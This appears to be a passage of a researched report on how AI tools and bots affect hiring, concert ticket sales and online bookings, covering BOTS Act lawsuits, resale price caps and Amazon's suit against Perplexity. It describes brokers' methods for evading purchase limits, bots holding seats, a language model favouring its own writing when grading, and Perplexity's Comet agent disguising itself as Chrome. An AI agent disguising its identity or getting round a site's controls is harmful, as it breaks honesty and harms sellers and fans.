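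Applicants interviewed by an AI agent were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants chose the AI when they had a choice. But technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews.

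This is strong evidence that an AI interview can give recruiters useful information about large numbers of applicants. It doesn't show that the same applicants would benefit if the number of posts were fixed. The recruitment firm could respond to better interviews by making more offers, but an employer with one vacancy can make only one hire, so better interviews would change who gets the job. Applicants may also learn to use software that suggests answers while they talk, which would give interviews the same problem as letters.

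### How employers deal with the flood

Many employers now use software to filter applications. LaMontagne, in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, cites a Stanford study that puts the share of companies using AI for this at 90 per cent and warns of racial and other biases. *Better Together* (2025) notes, in its account of an ordinary hiring round, that recruiters with thousands of applicants have to use some rough filter.

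Screening software produces a worse shortlist when the extra applicants are mostly unsuitable. Suppose 50 of an employer's 500 applicants are suitable, and the software correctly judges nine out of ten people in each group. It passes 45 suitable people and 45 unsuitable ones. If another 500 unsuitable people apply, it passes 45 suitable people and 95 unsuitable ones. The share of suitable people on the shortlist drops from a half to about a third, although the software is as accurate as before.

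Language models may also give higher marks to their own writing. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it consistently scored the ones it had helped to write higher, without being told which those were. An employer who screens with a language model could therefore push applicants towards using one, even if the human recruiters don't care whether they do.

Supervised tests are harder to fake than letters, but tests taken at home have much the same weakness as letters. Long tests also reduce the number of applications by putting off people who aren't very interested, but they put off busy people too. An applicant with a job and young children may want the post more than anyone and still not have three hours for a test.

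Referrals give employers information that a language model can't easily produce, because an employee who recommends a friend risks her own reputation if the friend turns out to be a bad hire. But they exclude anyone without the right contacts, as happens when landlords let flats to people they know.

Identity checks can stop one person from applying under ten names or sending somebody else to the interview. They don't reveal who wrote a cover letter or discourage a real applicant from applying for hundreds of jobs under her own name.

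### Why a limit on applications can help everyone

In the earlier example of 1,000 job-seekers and 100 employers, each employer might have time to read only 10 applications, chosen at random. If everyone applies for 5 posts, each employer receives 50 applications and reads a fifth of them, so an applicant can expect one employer to read hers. If everyone applies for 50 posts, each employer receives 500 and reads 2 per cent of them, so she can still expect only one to read hers, despite sending 45 more applications.

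An applicant can't escape this by cutting back on her own. If she sends 5 applications while everyone else sends 50, she has only about a one-in-ten chance of having any of them read. If a rule limited everyone to 5, her chances would be the same as when everyone sent 50, with most of the work saved. The best limit is more than one application each, because with only one, some employers would receive too few to fill their reading time while others received too many.

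Employers waste effort too, because a promising applicant may accept another job before they finish assessing her. This happens more often when everyone applies for more jobs, and an employer who expects it has less reason to assess anyone carefully.

Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria analyse both kinds of waste in *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (2021). In their model, applying is costly for applicants, screening is costly for employers, and neither side knows who is still available. They show that limiting the number of applications, or raising the cost of each one, can leave one or both sides better off. A website that makes applying as easy as possible can therefore harm its users.

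The case for limiting applications is weaker when employers want very different things. If a job-seeker can't tell which employers would want her, she gains from applying to many, and a strict limit might keep her from applying to the one that does. Limits work best when applicants already have a fair idea of where they would fit.

Freelancer already limits how many bids members can make each month. According to Cui and colleagues, free members can make 6, members paying $4.99 can make 50, and those paying $8.95 can make 100. These limits may explain why applications didn't surge after the AI tool appeared. They didn't prevent the longer rise that Galdin and Silbert found, because a limit on each person doesn't stop more people from joining. The price is also too low to make most workers think hard about where to apply, at about 9 cents a bid for somebody who uses all 100.

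### Paying to show interest

Job platforms can also let people apply freely but charge them to stand out. LaMontagne describes two experiments on online job markets by a team that included John Horton. In the first, applicants could bid platform coins for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. Winning a place raised the chance of being hired by 40.8 per cent.

About four-fifths of that increase came from being at the top. The rest came from a label, shown only to some employers, that revealed the applicant had paid. Being at the top largely moves attention from one applicant to another, since only three people can be there and the rest move down. The label gives employers new information, because workers paid on only 17 or 18 per cent of their applications, which showed which jobs they wanted most. Employers who saw the label were more likely to hire the same worker again later,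 which suggests that it led to better matches.

The second experiment replaced a free signal of workers' availability that was no longer informative. Workers could say how many hours a week they had available, and 88.6 per cent claimed at least 30, however busy they were. The researchers introduced an "Available Now" badge that cost about $0.30 a week and didn't affect search rankings. Employers who could see it signed about 2.6 per cent more contracts than those who couldn't. Some of the extra contracts may have gone to workers whom the other employers would otherwise have hired, so the gain to the whole market could be smaller.

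Surprisingly, even this small fee had an effect. Nearly 40 per cent of active workers were renting the badge by the end of the ten weeks, and they were already more successful than those who weren't. But thirty cents means more to someone with no income than to a well-paid freelancer, and raising the fee to keep the badge selective would put poorer workers at a greater disadvantage.

### A fixed number of preferences

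Giving every candidate the same small number of signals lets them show interest in a job without paying. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, has piloted a feature that gives candidates a limited number of "dream job" flags, according to LaMontagne. A flag is believable because a candidate who uses it on one employer can't use it on another.

American medicine has tried this on a much larger scale. New doctors apply to hospital training programmes, called residencies, and many apply to dozens because they fear not getting a place. Ear, nose and throat surgery introduced preference signals in the 2020-21 season, and many other specialties followed. Applicants can still apply widely, but they can send a signal of special interest to only a fixed number of programmes.

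Suppose 500 doctors each apply to all 50 programmes in a specialty and send five signals of interest. Every programme receives 500 applications but, on average, only 50 signals. If it has time for 50 interviews, it can begin with the people who most want to come, instead of guessing who they are from letters that are all enthusiastic.

Applicants have been much more likely to get interviews at programmes they signalled. The signal may not have caused the whole difference, because sensible applicants signal programmes where they already have a good chance. Popular programmes may receive far more signals than they can use, while others receive hardly any.

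When each applicant has many signals, the signals work more like a limit on applications. Orthopaedic surgery chose 30 per applicant. In the example, each programme would then receive an average of 300 signals, too many to identify its keenest applicants. But a programme with 300 interested people has little reason to interview anyone else, so applicants gain almost nothing by applying beyond the 30 programmes they signal.

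A language model can advise a doctor applying for residency on where to send her signals of interest, but it can't give her more of them, because residency applicants use a central service that identifies each of them. Ordinary job-seekers apply through many separate websites. If one site limits how many jobs a candidate can flag as a top choice, she can still name a different job as her top choice on another site.

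## Ticket limits in court and in the queue since 2021

In 2022 demand for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website. Fans, bots and resellers sent billions of requests, according to a report carried by Samaa TV, and the company cancelled its planned sale to the general public. That figure combines the three groups, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic came from bots. Ticketmaster blamed a cyberattack.

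The failure sped up an FTC investigation into whether Ticketmaster had a financial reason to let resellers break its rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* (2025). In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to prioritize the BOTS Act, the 2016 law against getting around ticket sellers' controls. The FTC had enforced it only once before, according to AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). The agency sued a broker in August 2025 and Ticketmaster a month later, and brought two more cases against brokers in 2026.

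### Key Investment Group

The first of these brokers was Key Investment Group, in Maryland. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Key bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster between November 2022 and the end of 2023, for nearly $57 million. For one Swift concert in Las Vegas with a limit of six tickets, it bought 273 through 49 accounts, an average of fewer than six each, so every account may have stayed within the limit. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, it bought 1,530 through 277 accounts, or about 5.5 each, so some individual accounts must have exceeded the limit.

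Ticketmaster compares names, billing addresses, card numbers and IP addresses, which identify the computers making purchases, to find accounts that belong to one buyer. Key allegedly got around these checks by using invented names, thousands of card numbers and services that hid its IP addresses. When Ticketmaster texted a code to confirm an account, Key could receive it on a SIM bank, a device that holds dozens of SIM cards. Key also bought accounts from strangers. Its flyers offered $5 for opening a Ticketmaster account and handing over the password, plus $5 to $20 each time the account received a presale code.

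Key's main defence is that people bought the tickets. In July 2025, before the FTC sued it, Key Investment Group (2025) sued the agency and stated that it bought tickets without bots. VCPost's *FTC Sues Ticket Broker for Using Fake Accounts* (2025), citing a CNN report, adds that the company said it used employees instead of automated systems. In Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), its lawyers argued that the BOTS Act is meant for people who use bots, and that Ticketmaster had known about Key's methods since at least 2018 and approved of them.

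The FTC's own complaint supports that second argument. A Ticketmaster slide from 2018 lists Key as a broker with 3,188 accounts. In February 2024, already aware of the FTC's investigation, Key wrote to Ticketmaster under the name Luis Koch and admitted buying 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert that had a limit of six. A support agent replied that the limit applied per account, so purchases with different accounts and cards were "within the guidelines", although Ticketmaster's published policy prohibited such purchases. The agent's email is weak evidence of what the company had decided, but the slide shows that people above the help desk knew about the accounts.

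### The April 2026 ruling

Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the case in April 2026. He noted in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) that the Act forbids "any person" to circumvent a seller's controls, without mentioning bots. He reasoned that people working together can do the same harm as a program. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, told the court that they had never meant it to cover only bots. The judge also rejected Key's argument that the Act was too vague to enforce against people who don't use bots.

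At this stage he had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether Key had broken the law. He also put off deciding whether Ticketmaster had encouraged the purchases and whether using many accounts and phone cards counted as circumvention. He did say that the Act can apply no matter how strictly a seller enforces its policies. Key's constitutional challenge was still pending in May, when the FTC asked the judge to reconsider letting it continue, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

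If other courts agree with him, a broker can't get around the Act by replacing software with staff. Ticketmaster objects that the FTC's reading could make anyone with several accounts liable. The objection is fair in principle, because a fan who opens a second account to get two extra seats has arguably done the same thing as Key on a smaller scale. But the brokers the FTC has sued so far allegedly bought tens of thousands of tickets or more.

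### Elite Events and REPS

Elite Events, a ticket broker in Georgia, recruited people it called "pullers" to open accounts and buy tickets, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). In November 2024 its chief operations officer emailed more than fifty employees and agents about a Tate McRae concert in Cleveland and told them to "buy all we can". Those who had already bought tickets to the concert were told to use a new account, card number and email address. Elite got 409 tickets through at least 55 accounts, paying $50 to $75 per ticket, and resold them for about $120 to $200 each.

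Over three years, Elite allegedly broke the limit at 2,431 events. It bought 86,869 tickets to those events and made more than $3.5 million in profit, or about $40 a ticket. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* reports that Elite's owners appeared in a CBS documentary about their business in April 2025.

Elite agreed to settle in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. The proposed order sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million but suspends all but $300,000 because the defendants say they can't pay the rest. It would also permanently bar them from using multiple accounts or disguised addresses to evade limits. The $300,000 comes to about $3.45 per ticket, compared with about $24 in the 2021 settlements and about $123 if the full penalty were paid.

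On 15 October 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC sued a much larger broker, REPS & Company of San Diego, and three of its executives. REPS allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets since 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*. Most of its buyers worked in the Philippines. They ran an average of 19 accounts each and had an "error bible" that explained how to get past Ticketmaster's security measures, according to EURweb's *Beyoncé Fans Targeted in Alleged $120M Ticket Resale Scheme, According to Feds*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

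The table compares four concerts from the Key and REPS cases. The REPS figures come from Complex's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*.

| Concert | Broker | Tickets | Accounts | Tickets per account | Gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, Las Vegas, 2023 | Key | 273 | 49 | 5.6 | $437 |
| Bruce Springsteen, MetLife Stadium, 2023 | Key | 1,530 | 277 | 5.5 | $14 |
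| Beyoncé, Kansas City, 2023 | REPS | 7,624 | about 1,300 | 5.9 | $109 |
| Pitbull, Syracuse, 2024 | REPS | 5,430 | 700 | 7.8 | $22 |

Most of these accounts would look fairly ordinary to a seller who checked them one at a time. The brokers' gains per ticket vary widely. Key made about $534 a ticket on 2,280 Swift tickets, but only about $18 a ticket on the 321,286 tickets to concerts and other performances that it bought between June 2022 and December 2023.

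REPS allegedly made a profit of $120.8 million on tickets that cost about $70 on average, which works out to $6.53 a ticket, according to New Santa Ana's *Feds sue So. California ticket broker over alleged $120.8M ticket resale scheme*. Brokers this large seem to earn a lot from a few shows and very little from many others.

Brokers' thin margins should make them easier to deter than Budish's example of a $50 ticket that resells for $200 suggests. A charge of $24 on every ticket would have turned REPS's alleged profit into a large loss. But the better brokers' chance of avoiding a penalty, the less it will deter them, and that chance has been good. The 2018 Ticketmaster slide that lists Key also lists a broker called Reps & Company, with 1,074 accounts and 102,968 concert tickets. The government did not sue until eight years later.

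### The case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster

That slide is also relevant to the FTC's largest ticketing case, which the agency and seven states filed against Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Ticketmaster hid fees until the end of the purchase, advertised ticket limits that it knew brokers were breaking, and sold the brokers' tickets on its own resale site.

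According to the FTC, a senior executive wrote in an internal email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to such brokers. Ticketmaster also gave brokers software called TradeDesk, which let them manage tickets bought through many accounts in one place. In 2021 Ticketmaster decided not to have an outside company verify buyers' identities because, the FTC says, this would have been "too effective".

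The alleged motive is that Ticketmaster can earn fees on the same seat more than once. Suppose it keeps $15 in fees on a $100 ticket. If a broker buys the ticket and resells it on Ticketmaster's site for $200, with resale fees of 20 per cent, Ticketmaster earns another $40. The FTC and the states say its resale fees came to as much as $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024, according to CelebrityAccess' *Ticketmaster Seeks Dismissal Of FTC Ticketing Case* (2026).

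The example overstates the incentive somewhat. Brokers often resell on other sites, where Ticketmaster earns nothing more, and artists may blame Ticketmaster when their fans can't get tickets. But unhappy artists have few alternatives, since Ticketmaster handles original ticket sales for about 80 per cent or more of major concert venues.

On the 2018 slide, Ticketmaster considered filtering out the concert tickets of five brokers who were breaking its rules on fictitious accounts, and estimated that this could reduce its operating income by just under $1 million. That is a small sum for a company of this size and can't explain much on its own. Ticketmaster also warned of a "serious negative economic impact" from applying an eight-ticket limit to everyone, which suggests that it worried more about a general crackdown.

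In January 2026, Ticketmaster responded to the FTC by arguing that the Act applies to resellers who use bots, not to the platforms that host them. After Judge Russell's ruling in the Key case, Live Nation and Ticketmaster filed *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), which points out that Key is accused of circumventing controls, whereas Ticketmaster is accused of selling tickets that others obtained by circumventing them. The companies also argue that Congress passed the Act to support platforms against scalpers, and that the FTC hasn't connected any resale listing to the circumvention of any particular control.

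On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California let the case continue. She found it plausible that Ticketmaster hadn't enforced its own resale policies, according to *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case* (Atkins, 2026). As in Maryland, the ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

Much of the case now depends on whether a website "sells" a ticket when it lists one for a broker and takes a fee. The Act covers sellers who knew or should have known how a ticket was obtained, so the internal emails are very damaging if Ticketmaster counts as a seller. If it is only a host, its executives' knowledge matters much less under the Act, but the claims about deceptive fees and limits would remain.

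Live Nation also warns that the FTC's approach could make things worse for fans. In its October 2026 answer, it argues that a seller with no purchase limits and no defences against bots can't be liable under the Act, because there is nothing to circumvent (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Sellers might therefore drop both. That reading of the statute is reasonable, but sellers don't make the decision alone. AXS, a Ticketmaster competitor, says in its terms that its clients often set the limits, and an artist who wants a limit of four tickets is unlikely to accept a ticketing company that refuses to impose one.

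The FTC has to argue in the Key case that Ticketmaster had real controls, and in its case against Ticketmaster that the company knowingly let brokers past them. Both can be true, because a company can run software that blocks most suspicious purchases while its managers choose not to pursue the large brokers who get through.

### Three disrupted sales in autumn 2026

While these cases went on, bots reportedly disrupted three large sales within a few weeks. The singer Raye received 1.8 million registrations for a presale for her October concert at the Royal Albert Hall in London, which holds about 5,000 people. Garth Brooks added a matinee in Kansas City on 7 November, and more than 90,000 users joined the online queue when tickets went on sale. AXS and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks cancelled the show. Five days after that sale, Sam Fender's team halted a presale for two stadium concerts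 in Newcastle and moved it to the next morning. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) describes all three.

The claims about bots come from the artists' teams and the ticket sellers. According to LBC's *Viagogo calls for ticket market overhaul after Raye's 'absurd' anti-bot measures*, Raye's team checked her registrations by hand and reported "hundreds of thousands" of fakes. If that means fewer than a million, more than 800,000 registrations were real, or at least 160 for every place, so most of her fans would have missed out even without bots.

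KSHB reported Brooks's own claim that most of his queue consisted of bots. In Fender's case, the ticketing company Gigantic confirmed unusually high volumes of suspicious activity, which caused technical errors. This evidence is somewhat better because Gigantic ran the system, but a seller whose website has failed also has a reason to blame an attack. There is no independent count for any of the three sales.

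Nobody has shown that AI was involved either. Hypebot reported that AI bots had flooded Raye's registrations but gave no evidence. An ordinary script with a supply of email addresses can fill in a registration form thousands of times, as the Wiseguy case showed long before language models existed.

Sellers' own totals are hard to interpret too. Ticketmaster claims it blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. If an attempt means a single request to the website, about 3,000 programs each sending one request a second would produce that number.

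A Guardian investigation found one seller on StubHub offering more than 2,000 tickets to U2's 2027 concerts in London, including 1,800 for the same night, according to MusicRadar's *Have they seen evidence of Vladyslav's receipts?* Only 562 of the 7,819 U2 tickets on the site came from private individuals who couldn't go or had bought too many. MusicRadar presumed that the large seller had used bots, but he could instead have used many human buyers, as Elite and REPS allegedly did, or listed tickets he didn't yet have. A campaigner quoted in the article asked whether StubHub had seen any receipts.

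### How held seats can spoil a sale

Brooks also said the bots were holding tickets across the floor and lower bowl, the best seats in the arena. Nobody else can buy a seat while it is in someone's basket, so bots can ruin a sale without buying anything.

Suppose an arena has 5,000 good seats, a limit of eight per customer and a ten-minute hold on seats in a basket. A bot user needs only 625 baskets to hold every good seat. When the holds expire, the seats return to the map and the bots take them again before a person can click. After an hour the seller may have sold none of them, while thousands of fans have found no good seats available and have either given up or bought worse ones.

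Those 625 baskets would belong to fewer than 1% of the visitors in a queue of 90,000. If those visitors got in early, Brooks could be right about the held seats even if he is wrong that most of the queue was bots.

The person running the bots pays nothing to hold seats, and the seller can't easily tell a bot's basket from that of a fan who is looking for a credit card. If the seller cancels all the holds, the bots can grab the seats again. If it stops the sale, it disappoints the fans who were about to pay. When Brooks cancelled, people who had already bought tickets also missed out on the show, although they got refunds.

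Shorter holds would help a little, but they would also hurt people who type slowly or need to check with a friend. A stronger defence is to allow each verified customer one hold at a time, but the seller would again have to tell real customers from invented ones. The seller could also collect the seats from expired holds and offer them to people drawn at random from the queue. As in the batch lottery for visa appointments, speed would no longer help, but the seller would still have to check identities.

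### Britain's planned price cap

A ban on profitable resale would remove the main reason to get around ticket limits. The British government announced in November 2025 that it would ban reselling tickets to live events for more than their original cost, including unavoidable fees. The Department for Business & Trade estimated in *Government bans ticket touting to protect fans from rip-off prices* that resale tickets would be £37 cheaper on average and that fans would save £112 million a year. Those figures imply about three million resold tickets a year.

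In May 2026 the government promised only a draft bill. At the start of December it said it would skip the draft and bring a full bill to Parliament within weeks, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law*. The cap was still a plan in early December 2026. TicketNews' *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Resale Price Cap* (2026) points out that skipping the draft also meant dropping the early committee scrutiny in Parliament that a minister had promised in September.

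Besides the cap, the planned law would limit the fees that resale sites charge, since a site could otherwise take the forbidden profit as a fee. Nobody could resell more tickets to an event than the original seller allowed them to buy. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The law would also impose duties on social media companies.

Resale sites would have to enforce the price cap but not the limit on how many tickets each person resells, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ticket Touting To Be Banned Sooner Than Expected* (2026). This gap matters less if the price cap works, because a reseller who can't make a profit has no reason to buy 2,000 tickets. If sellers get around the cap, for example by taking extra money privately, the sites still won't have to check how many tickets each one sells.

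Viagogo, a resale company that operates as StubHub in the United States, says price caps push fans towards unregulated sellers and fraud. The British debate includes little evidence from other countries on this point. In City AM's *Ticket tout bill branded as 'not enough' as Labour confirms crackdown*, a Viagogo executive said that caps in other markets had coincided with more fraud. But the British cap would hurt his company, and fraud can rise for other reasons. Britain had no legal cap in 2025, when reported losses from ticket fraud there rose to £9.7 million.

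If the government's estimate of savings from the cap is right, reported fraud would have to grow to more than twelve times its 2025 level before the extra losses cancelled out what fans saved. The real margin is smaller because many victims don't report fraud, and the estimate assumes that sellers obey the law. Still, Viagogo would need much stronger evidence than it has offered to show that the risk of fraud is a good reason to reject the cap.

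### Who would gain from a cap

Viagogo's complaint about competition is more persuasive. The proposed law would restrict resale sites but not original sales, which Viagogo estimates account for 94 per cent of tickets bought. Ticketmaster supports the law and has limited resale prices on its own British site since 2018, according to TicketNews' *Ticketmaster Applauds UK Resale Price Cap as Questions Remain Over Competition* (2026). The cap would impose a similar restriction on its competitors, while Ticketmaster could still raise its own prices when demand is high. Officials didn't tell TicketNews whether the law would include safeguards against this advantage.

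In the United States, where the FTC accuses Ticketmaster of profiting from brokers, a trade body for talent agents also wants a price cap. Houghton (2026) reports in *Live Music Industry News* that the group welcomed the REPS case and blamed "an army of bots", although the published allegations are mostly about human workers with many accounts. A price cap would work against both bots and human workers, since it removes the profit however the broker got the ticket.

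Viagogo proposes instead that several companies sell tickets to the same event, as happens with airline seats. It says the sellers could share information about bots and compete to offer fans better service. Viagogo has an interest in this too, because it is expanding into original ticket sales. But competition could weaken the incentive the FTC describes, since an artist could more easily leave a seller that tolerated brokers.

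Having several sellers would also make purchase limits harder to enforce. If four companies each allow four tickets, one person can buy sixteen under their real name. To prevent this, the companies would have to check each buyer against a shared record, which somebody would have to run. The record could stop a broker from using the same name and card with every seller, but it wouldn't catch a broker who hired a different real person for each account.

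## Booking assistants for ordinary users and the rules on letting them in

Brokers have had buying software for decades. Ordinary customers can now ask an AI assistant to look for a table, ticket or appointment, although many assistants leave the user to make the booking.

### What the assistants do

An assistant may find a free slot, give the user a link to book it, or complete the booking for her. If she has to book it herself and many people want the same slot, someone else can take it while she is typing in her details.

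Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, finds restaurant tables but leaves the user to complete the booking. According to Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*, it checks several reservation platforms for tables that fit the request, then sends the user to the booking page. Its partners include OpenTable, Resy, Ticketmaster, StubHub and SeatGeek. PhocusWire's *Google expands AI Mode, adds features* reported that the feature, which also covered event tickets and local appointments, began as an experiment for American subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan.

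In April 2026 Google extended the restaurant feature to Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the UK, according to Jetstream's *AI Mode “Agentic Capabilities” Now Expanded to 8 Countries* (2026). Japan followed in November. Google's advertising slightly overstates what the feature does. In *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* (2026), Google promises to take diners from "initial craving to confirmed reservation in just a few steps", but Tarre explains in *Google adds restaurant bookings to AI Mode in Search* (2026) that users of the same feature in New Zealand still finish on the booking site.

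AI Mode began completing some hotel bookings in the United States in August 2026, with ten partners (Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). The hotel remains the merchant of record, meaning it takes the payment and is responsible for the sale. In November Google also added booking buttons for home services, through companies such as Angi and Thumbtack (Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration*). Hotel rooms and plumbing appointments are usually easier to get than a Saturday table at a popular restaurant.

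Ticket companies have mostly used assistants to help people find events. The ticketing consultant Chambers (2026), in *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)*, lists StubHub's app in ChatGPT from December 2025, SeatGeek's from March 2026 and Ticketmaster's link with Google's Gemini from August. StubHub and Ticketmaster both describe these services as "discovery". On StubHub, a fan who finds a seat this way may be buying it from a broker who got the ticket before she could.

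OpenTable has its own assistant, Concierge, which answers questions about more than 60,000 restaurants. According to City AM's *OpenTable launches AI concierge*, it couldn't book tables when it launched, but the company planned to add booking.

Some agents operate a web browser, clicking and typing much as a customer would, so they can try to buy from businesses that never agreed to work with them. These agents include OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Meta's Muse and the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity.

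There doesn't seem to be any independent test of how well these assistants compete for slots in high demand. Suppose a restaurant releases its tables at 10am and they are gone in 20 seconds. An assistant that finds a table in 5 seconds and hands over a link is no help if its user needs another 30 to log in and confirm. A browser agent may also be too slow, since it has to process each page and work out what to click. At 4 seconds a step, a ten-step booking takes 40 seconds, whereas a reseller's script has the steps programmed in advance and might finish in two seconds.

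A fair test would randomly assign people to book by hand, with an assistant or with a script, and compare how often each group got a table over many reservation releases. It should also cover cancellations, where an assistant that checked for openings all day could help even if it was slow.

### A fan's assistant and a reseller's bot look alike

Suppose a fan's agent signs in to her account, chooses two seats and pays with her card, and a broker's program does the same with one of his 300 accounts. Both purchases look ordinary to the ticket site. To tell the buyers apart, the site would have to connect the broker's account with his other 299 or wait to see whether the tickets were listed for resale. Speed is a poor guide, because the fan's agent may also be faster than a person, and a careful broker can slow his program down.

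Honest labelling would only partly help. Browsers send websites a short piece of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the program making the request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Even if every company labelled its assistant honestly, a broker could copy the string of an approved one. A digital signature is much harder to copy and could prove that a request came from Google's assistant, for example, but it wouldn't show whether the person using the assistant was a fan or a broker.

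Even well-meaning users can overload a site. An agent that checks for cancellations every ten seconds makes 8,640 requests a day, and 10,000 such agents would make 86 million, well above what the British driving test site gets. Formal partnerships can avoid much of this traffic, because a booking company can send one feed of free slots to an assistant that serves everyone, but the booking company then chooses which assistants get the feed.

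### One fan's agent under the BOTS Act

The BOTS Act prohibits getting around a ticket seller's controls, not automation itself. If a fan has an agent buy a ticket for her own use, her legal position under the Act depends on whether the agent bypasses those controls.

| What the agent does | Likely position under the Act | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| Buys two tickets where the limit is four, defeating no control | Lawful | Follows directly from the wording |
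| Gets past a test that keeps programs out of the queue | Probably unlawful if the test protects the posted order of purchase | Inference from the wording |
| Ignores a ban on agents that appears only in the site's terms | Probably outside the Act, but perhaps a breach of contract | Inference from the wording |
| Uses a second account to exceed the limit | Possibly unlawful | A Maryland judge has left open whether using many accounts is circumvention |

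The government has brought its cases under the Act against brokers and Ticketmaster, so those cases don't show how the law applies to a fan using one agent. The FTC might leave her alone because she means well, but the Act's ban on circumvention has no exception for personal use.

In practice the queue test is likely to matter most. Sellers try hardest to keep programs out of popular sales, so an agent would often have to stop and let its owner pass the test herself. That is legally safer for her but removes much of the convenience.

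### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case on agents that act for users is about shopping. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had already demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, according to Search Engine Journal. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has that user's permissions.

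Amazon's suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An appeals court soon put her order on hold and overturned it on 4 August.

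The appeal depended on how Comet works. When a user asks it to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. All contact with Amazon comes from her own browser, not from Perplexity's servers.

The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one who enters Amazon's site. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent.

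The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray point out that a product whose own servers contacted the website might fare differently. The judges also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service, and they didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and lost in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the trial judge suggested at a November hearing that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. Such a claim would fit the August ruling, since employees are people and their acts can be Perplexity's own. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported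 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, leaving the case undecided.

The August ruling makes it harder to bring a hacking claim against the developer of an agent that buys concert tickets, at least where the agent works through the user's own browser. But if the user is the one who enters the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. A court might apply the same reasoning to the BOTS Act, a different law that applies to "any person", and hold her responsible if her agent got past a control, though this is a guess.

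Developers may also be held liable. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers, and won on several legal grounds. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman wonders whether Ticketmaster's win is consistent with the new ruling, and thinks courts may now look closely at how much help a developer gives.

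### May people delegate what they may do themselves?

Perplexity's supporters see the dispute as one about users' freedom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined a brief supporting the company (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

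The argument for letting agents in is attractive, but it gives less support to letting them do as they like. If a woman may book a table herself, she may ask her husband to do it, so it is hard to see why she shouldn't ask a program. People who can't easily use a mouse or read the site's language have an even stronger claim. But a program can check the page every ten seconds for a month, which a person wouldn't do, so a permission that does little harm at human speed can cause real trouble when software uses it.

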